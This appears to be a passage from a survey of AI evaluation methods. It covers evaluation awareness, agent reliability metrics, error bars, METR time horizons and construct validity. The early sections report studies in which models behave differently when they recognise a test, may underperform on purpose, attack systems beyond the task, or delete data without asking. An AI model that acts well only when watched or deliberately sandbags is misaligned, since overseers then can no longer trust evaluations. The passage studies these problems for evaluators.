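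The same dependence on context limits automatic safety filters. Three filters that were given only an agent's proposed action missed all 24 harmful choices in the hand-written scenarios, since "log and wait" looks harmless on its own. A language model that was also given the state of the system caught all 24.

### How evaluators measure test recognition

The context includes the test itself, and a model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to consider unprompted whether it is being tested and act on that.

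Evaluators measure this ability by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the best model in that study had an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 transcripts and chose up to five questions for each model, because wording that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Every judge model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so mixing sources carelessly can change which model seems most aware.

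Smaller open models are worse at telling tests from real requests, and some rely on a narrow pattern. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, and 24 beat chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The study then used prompts in which real requests could look like benchmark questions and test questions could look casual. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had been labeling almost everything in benchmark format as a test.

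Another method is to count how often a model mentions, unprompted, in its written reasoning that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, gives several such rates. Some come from Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model for deception and sabotage.

| Setting | Model | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
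| Original internal coding work | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulated internal coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated internal coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

These rates probably understate how often models recognize tests, because a model may do so without writing it down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and not always put into words.

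### Why recognition weakens a good result

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test and behaves badly half the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it passes 95% of them. A model that always behaves well passes every test, so five independent passes multiply the odds that a model is this second kind rather than the first by only about 1.3. If the first model recognizes half of the tests, it passes 75%, and the factor is about 4.2. If it recognizes every test, the factor is 1 however many tests it passes.

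A model's ability to recognize a test is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for most tests of ability. A model that knows it is being tested for honesty may need nothing else to pass, whereas it would still have to work out the answer to a question it recognized as part of an algebra exam.

Evaluators have discounted results for this reason. Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behavior in real situations. Apollo said that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

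In one test, agents faced extremely hard hacking problems and could get a flag by attacking a system they had no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the setup is contrived and easy to recognize, and that Astra wrote about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI says Astra's remarks were mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also wrote about the planted system but attacked it in most runs, so recognizing the trap doesn't ensure good behavior, though Astra may respond to recognition differently.

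### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model can recognize that it is being tested and still behave the same way. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 had significantly higher evaluation awareness than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

OpenAI checked whether Astra behaved better than Sol because it was aware of being tested. It had both models write a new final turn for each of 54,218 past coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious problems, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, which is 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could.

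Nayan and colleagues varied what they told models about a request. Across 35 open models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when they told the models that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they told them that the situation was real. If these models had behaved better only for a grader, they should have complied clearly more often when told that the situation was real than when told about the grader. But models may react differently to being told about grading than to working it out for themselves.

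A more direct experiment changed the model's reasoning. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, first ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. It refused in 34.7% of runs where it didn't mention a test, 42.6% where it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% where it thought the user was testing its safety. The more obviously harmful prompts might have caused both the suspicion and the refusals, so the researchers took runs with no mention of a test and replaced one sentence of the reasoning. Compliance differed by 21.9 percentage points between a sentence about testing the ability to follow complex instructions and one about testing the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about which sentence raised compliance, so the result is good evidence that a belief about the test's purpose can change this model's behavior, but not of the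 direction of the change.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. However, in earlier security incidents, other models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, so an agent's belief that its environment is simulated offers little protection.

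A model may also give wrong answers on purpose when it notices that someone is testing it for a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a check of 800 transcripts from biological, chemical and hacking tests found no signs of deliberate underperformance that would have affected the results.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its past coding tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Anthropic also starts some of its simulated audits from real sessions, but sparingly. Relying on them too much can make the audit too specific to one situation, and a session produced by an older model may look unnatural to a new one.

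## Success on repeated attempts

A model can get different results on the same test because language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random. An agent that takes a different first step may reach a completely different result. One attempt is therefore weak evidence of how the next will go. Evaluators who repeat each task can measure the share of tasks on which a model succeeds at least once and the share on which it succeeds every time.

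### At least once, or every time

The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If a model has a success rate p on some task and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose two agents both succeed on 70% of their attempts. One is erratic and has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The other is steady and solves the same 70% of the tasks every time, but never solves the rest.

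| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 99.8% | 70% |
| pass^5 | 16.8% | 70% |
| Tasks where most of five attempts succeed | 83.7% | 70% |

Evaluators have to calculate these figures for each task and then average them. Starting from the average score of 70% would give both agents a pass^5 of 16.8%.

The erratic agent's results support the claim that it can do almost all of the tasks, but not that it reliably does any of them. The steady agent reliably does 70% of the tasks, and nothing suggests that it can do the others, at least with this setup.

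Which agent is more useful depends on what happens to the failed attempts. If the task is to write a proof, a proof checker can reject four bad attempts and keep the good one, so the erratic agent is much better. A wrong refund to a customer is harder to take back, so pass^k is the right measure for an agent that issues refunds. For a dangerous capability, pass@k is usually the right measure, since an attacker can keep trying.

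A high pass@k can also come from luck. A model that guesses among four options has a pass@10 of 94%.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same.
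- **Robustness:** whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks its operating rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

They measure outcome consistency as follows, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task:

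outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. The steady agent scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 on every task. These values assume a very large number of runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.33 on average, because sometimes all five runs succeed or all five fail by chance.

This measure is only partly independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with average accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds.

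The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, it used the 165 tasks in the validation set, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the team gave agents five paraphrases of the instructions, made tools fail with 20% probability, or changed the names and formats in the tools. It also asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

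Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well. Sensitivity to rewording varied much more between models, and the newest models had improved only modestly.

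Part of the flat trend comes from how the overall score is calculated. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is the average of three ratios. Two of those ratios, for tool failures and changed formats, were already near their maximum for most models, so two ninths of the overall score had little room to rise.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary. For outcome consistency, the formula may also explain the result, because a small model that nearly always fails a hard task gets a high consistency score on it.

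Predictability improved in one respect, calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Many of the earlier models were poorly calibrated, and recent ones, particularly the Claude models, were noticeably better. But calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily show which answers are wrong. If the steady agent reported 70% confidence on every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a user couldn't tell which 30% to check. The study separately measures discrimination, the probability that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

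Recent models also broke fewer of τ-bench's rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation in every model. The team left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Marking errors can distort these measures. When the team included the 24 faulty tasks, agents looked less predictable. An agent that solves a task and says so confidently will appear overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

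Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one harness on each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures and weights is partly subjective, and consistency isn't always desirable, for instance in an agent that suggests ideas. The team turned off random word choice where possible, so users who leave it on to get better answers may see less reliable behavior than the team did.

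### Why mastery may not make an agent reliable

Differences between the tasks explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who found that models answer consistently once they have mastered a task. They used short questions with one final answer, while an agent has to complete many steps.

Suppose a model gets 99.5% of its steps right. It would answer a one-step question correctly in all 24 of Ashury-Tahan's configurations 89% of the time. It would complete a 50-step task without a mistake 78% of the time, but would do so five times in a row only 29% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so their success rates may fall less steeply. Still, a model with the same accuracy per step can look robust in one study and unreliable in the other.

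Ashury-Tahan's clearest cases of consistency came from datasets where models scored 95% or more. Large accuracy gains in the middle of the range don't guarantee much consistency. An agent that improves from 50% to 75% raises its lowest possible outcome consistency from 0 to 0.25, and a further improvement to 95% raises it to 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

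The two studies also used different models. Ashury-Tahan's team tested nine open models without visible reasoning, while the agent study tested 15 commercial models. The findings come closest to conflicting on differences in wording, because Ashury-Tahan's team found that no type of edit hurt performance much. The agent study divides accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1, so chance can lower the ratio but can't raise it above 1. On τ-bench, with five runs on each of 26 tasks, an erratic agent whose accuracy didn't depend on wording would average about 0.97. The cap can therefore explain small losses but not large differences between models.

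The agent study is more convincing on whether evaluators should measure reliability separately, because even in Ashury-Tahan's experiments, two models with nearly the same score differed widely in consistency. Researchers could find out how much the number of steps matters by applying both sets of measures to the same models on short and long versions of the same tasks.

### Error bars

A score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and an error bar shows how far chance could have moved it. For n independent results with an average of p:

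standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 200 independent questions and a score of 70%, that is 6.4 points either way.

Repeated runs of one task may not be independent. The steady agent always gets the same result on a given task, so repeat runs add no information. Its five runs on 26 tasks give 130 results, but only 26 independent ones.

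| 95% interval around a score of 70% | 26 tasks, five runs each | 165 tasks, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | ±7.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| Steady agent | ±17.6 points | ±7.0 points |

These intervals describe how the score might change with new tasks from the same source. The steady agent would score exactly the same if it repeated the same 26 tasks, but a different 26 might well have given a score of 55% or 85%. An evaluator could easily mistake the agent's stability on repeated tasks for a precise score.

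Questions can form clusters in the same way when they share a template, a reading passage or a piece of software. If each cluster contains m results, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the standard error becomes:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

The correlation is 0 for the erratic agent's runs and 1 for the steady agent's. If the 200 questions come in 20 groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the interval grows from ±6.4 to about ±12 points, as if there were 54 independent questions.

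METR uses a method that needs no estimate of the correlation. According to METR (2026), its task collection in March had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. To make each simulated collection, a computer draws families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks from those families and attempts from those tasks. It recalculates the result for each collection, and the spread of the results gives the interval. METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a one-task family instead of 16 times.

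When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them more precisely by taking the difference between their scores on each task. A hard task often lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect.

### What a 50% time horizon says

METR measures its time horizons in human working time, at a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

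A time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and an agent may finish it much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, so a model's chances on individual tasks can differ. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, its average chance across the whole group would be about 34% of succeeding on all five attempts (pass^5) and about 66% of succeeding at least once (pass@5). For an agent with a 50% chance on every task, those figures would be 3% and 97%.

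METR calculates horizons by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 was 25 minutes. Together with the published 50% horizon, that figure implies a β of about 0.8, which is enough to calculate the rest of the curve.

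| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | Published |
| 80% | 25 minutes | Published |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About half a minute | Calculated from the curve |

The last figure mainly shows the limits of the method, rather than GPT-5's ability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Its 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate as its 50% horizons, so METR expects a similar trend at higher thresholds.

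For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour. If the best model in November had a curve like GPT-5's or Opus 4.6's, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of somewhere between two and a half and five hours. This is a rough guess, because the tasks had changed and the steepness of the curve differs between models, but it gives an idea of how much less work a company could hand over if it needed the model to succeed four times out of five.

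Even the 50% figure is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the model had solved most of the tasks and few long ones remained. The figure also depends on results for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon itself. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. Its failure on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the curve down.

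The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The intervals widened by 14%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

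*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizon estimates are about ten times too high, because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. That is hard to reconcile with METR's own checks. METR tried about a dozen ways of estimating the horizon for Opus 4.6, including averaging success on tasks of similar length, which makes no assumption about difficulty. The 80% estimates differed by a factor of about two, and for recent models the alternative methods often gave higher estimates.

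Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human completion times for 228 tasks with the tasks' difficulty for 26 AI systems. Among tasks with human times between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose with human time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

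### Consistent and still narrow

Suppose an airline's agent approves every refund request without using the refund policy, and 70% of the requests in a test deserve a refund. The agent gets the same 70% right every time, so its outcome consistency is a perfect 1. If it always reports 70% confidence, it is also perfectly calibrated.

Repeated attempts help rule out luck. A model that guesses at random among four options gets the same question right five times in a row only 0.1% of the time. But a model that relies on a narrow pattern can answer correctly every time, as a model with a general capability would. A man who has memorized the labels of his employer's Ming vases, for example, can identify those vases every time even if he can't recognize any others.

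Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For the refund agent, the evidence supports only the claim that it reliably handles requests that deserve a refund. If the airline changed its policy so that only 20% of the same requests qualified, the agent would score 20% while remaining perfectly consistent. Extending the claim to refund decisions in general would require testing the agent on new requests under different policies, and extending it further would require testing in environments that the developer had held out.

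## Whether a score predicts other results

The airline's refund agent was perfectly consistent without having a general capability. If a score does reflect a general capability, a model that scores well should also do well on other tests of that capability and in real work. Psychologists have long studied this problem as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

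### Four kinds of evidence about a test

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl asked how to check a test of a construct, their term for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. In one example, test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation is 1 when two quantities rise exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship.) The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may instead measure ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. If the scores also match friends' ratings of how tense each student is, and have almost no correlation with career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

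A language model's mathematical ability is also a construct, because evaluators see only the answers. Four kinds of evidence help show whether a test measures it.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the whole ability | A test of school mathematics includes geometry and fractions as well as sums |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models that do well on one set of competition problems do well on another |
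| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other abilities | The two competition scores match each other better than either matches a history quiz |
| Criterion | Scores agree with an outcome people care about | Models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in real tax returns |

Criterion validity can be weak even when the tasks look realistic, as METR found when project maintainers reviewed code that had passed SWE-bench Verified.

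*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) named convergent and discriminant validity and warned that two tests may agree only because they share a method. In one animal study it describes, hunger and thirst had a correlation of 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel, but 0.54 when both were measured with a different apparatus. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with the other apparatus had a correlation of only 0.48. Similarly, a mathematics test and a history test may agree because both are multiple choice and some models handle that format better than others. Agreement between tests in different formats is therefore better evidence of a general capability.

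### How benchmark makers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how benchmark makers support their claims. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its makers drew.

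Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. A claim of convergent validity requires at least a comparison with other benchmarks that measure something similar, and about a third (35.2%) made one. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

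These figures are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, although its users then have less reason to trust it.

Bean and colleagues give an example of poor content validity from mathematics. Contestants take the AIME, an American competition exam, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but find it less clear what a good score implies about logical reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl had earlier argued that researchers validate a particular inference from a test, and that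 one test can support some inferences and not others.

Psychologists don't always follow this advice either. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

### A hidden capability behind several scores

Researchers can study convergent validity with a latent factor model. It assumes that each language model has some level of a capability that nobody can see, and that every test score depends partly on it:

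score = loading × capability + error

A test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the capability. The error is everything else that affects the scores, such as confusing wording or luck. Researchers estimate the loadings from how scores on different tests vary together across many models.

To see how, rescale the scores and the capability so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. The correlation between two tests is then the average of their scores multiplied together:

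average of (loading₁ × capability + error₁) × (loading₂ × capability + error₂)

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the capability, every term that contains an error averages to zero. The average of the capability squared is 1, which leaves:

correlation = loading₁ × loading₂

Suppose three mathematics tests have correlations of 0.72 between A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C. If a single common factor explains these correlations, the square of A's loading on that factor is (0.72 × 0.63) ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. A fourth test, D, correlates much more weakly with the other three.

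| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with D | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 | |
| Loading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of the variation in scores due to the capability | 81% | 64% | 49% | 9% |

Three tests are too few to check the assumption of a single capability, because their three correlations are just enough to calculate their three loadings. The fourth test makes a check possible, because if the assumption is right, its loading must be the same whichever of the other three tests is used to calculate it. Here, 0.27 ÷ 0.9, 0.24 ÷ 0.8 and 0.21 ÷ 0.7 all equal 0.3.

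Scores on D may not follow the pattern of the other tests because D has too few items or marks answers badly. An evaluator can check this by splitting D in half and comparing each model's scores on the two halves. If the two sets of scores agree closely, noise isn't the reason. D may instead measure a different part of mathematics, such as writing proofs, while the other tests ask only for a number.

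D may also be the only good test of the four. If A, B and C are public and their answers have leaked, the "capability" they share may be largely exposure to the answers, and a private test would correlate weakly with all of them. The loadings would look the same in this case, so an evaluator can't tell which tests are good by counting how many agree. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two tests of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct.

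### Capability or model size

After a factor analysis, researchers name the hidden capability by looking at which tests have high loadings, and they may choose the wrong name. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor in studies of language models is often just model size, the number of adjustable values in the model. Larger models do better on almost every test, so scores on different tests rise together, and the analysis represents this shared increase as one dominant factor. In a 2023 study of 29 models, the factor that the researchers called "comprehension" had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

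Age causes a similar problem in tests of children. Cronbach and Meehl expected scores on an intelligence test to rise with age, but wrote that an item that correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect. Such an item could measure little besides age.

Kearns analyzed how 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice tasks. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Model size, on a logarithmic scale, explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

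Computer scientists approached the same problem through scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which start from a model's existing benchmark scores instead. They boil these down to a few summary numbers, c₁, c₂ and c₃, and use those to predict the score on another task:

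predicted score = S(a + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₃c₃)

S is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The summary numbers come from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that differ most between models. Kearns objects that this method does not allow for error in the individual benchmarks. If one benchmark has an odd formatting rule that some models handle badly, the rule's effect ends up in the summary numbers as if it were part of a capability. The numbers then overfit the original benchmarks and give worse predictions for benchmarks without the rule.

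The structured capabilities model, which Kearns proposes, combines the two approaches. It lets size influence capabilities, as in a scaling law, and keeps a separate error for each test, as in a factor model. In simplified form:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = S(loading × capability + error)

The full version has five capabilities and allows for guessing. To test it, Kearns held out each of the 19 parts in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out part to fit how those capabilities relate to it, and predicted the top 20%. The errors below are mean squared errors on a transformed scale, so they aren't percentage points. The last column leaves out one part, Temporal sequences, because its errors were far larger than the rest.

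| Prediction from | Error, all 19 parts | Error, 18 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Kearns's model had a lower error than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 parts, but a method with no real advantage would do better on at least 12 about 18% of the time. Kearns also reports that the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference comes from Temporal sequences. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer either method. Both methods had a lower error than predictions from size on all 19 parts, so a model's other scores contain useful information that its size does not.

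This also counts against Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor is an illusion caused by size. In the structured model, the largest factor accounted for only 41% of the explained variation, compared with 72% before. But a version with the S-shaped curve but without size also gave 41%, so the drop seems to come from the curve rather than from size. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between the 19 parts only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size is apparently a large part of what the scores have in common, but not all of it.

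### Rating what each task demands

The results of a factor model depend on which language models are in the sample. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this by rating what each task demands. They wrote rating guides for 18 kinds of demand, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, and five concern knowledge of different fields. The other two are how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate number gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

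In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for it, a model has to work out where she believes it is. The puzzle might rate 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each item, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

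Zhou and colleagues then built a profile of each language model, one scale at a time:

1. They selected the items on which no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring.
2. They calculated how often the model succeeded at each level of that demand.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve and took the level at which the model had a 50% chance of success as its ability.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. An ability depends less on the mix of test items than an average score does. Llama got 62% of the selected science items right, and adding many copies of the hardest ones would lower that score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. METR calculates time horizons in much the same way as abilities, with human working time in place of demand.

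If a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the item demands 4. Zhou and colleagues got better predictions than this direct comparison gives by training a small statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program learned from the items' demand ratings, their guessability, and whether the model had answered them correctly. The researchers compared this method with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used a numerical summary of the question's words. The table gives each method's AUC for telling successes from failures, where random guessing gives 0.5.

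| What was new in the test | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the items | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings had no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks and a modest one on new benchmarks, but their predicted probabilities were much more accurate. On new benchmarks, those probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

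Reasoning models were harder to predict. Moving from familiar tasks to new benchmarks lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which is plausible because o1 got 84% of the collection right. The scales may also miss something that matters for reasoning models, and the study includes no reasoning models from 2026. Zhou and colleagues expect that an important share of the predictability comes from how guessable, long and unusual the items are. If so, part of the method's success comes from item features that are largely unrelated to the abilities in a profile.

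A later version of the study appeared in Nature in April 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure isn't comparable with the AUCs in the 2025 version, which were 0.85 and 0.84 for these two models on new tasks. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so a baseline that always predicted success would have been 71% accurate for that model.

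The Nature version is also relevant to the dispute over whether language models can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* attributes the contradictory claims to tests that require very different levels of the same abilities. Microsoft notes that one model can score above 90% on an easier "reasoning" test and below 15% on a harder one. Difficulty could also explain the results of a test like D. If nearly every model fails it, its scores barely vary, so they can't rise and fall much with scores on easier tests.

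### What a successful prediction supports

A capability extends to untested items, so predicting a model's results on new items directly tests the claim that it has the capability. Evaluators also have to make their predictions in advance, which keeps them from explaining away a failure afterwards as von Osten did.

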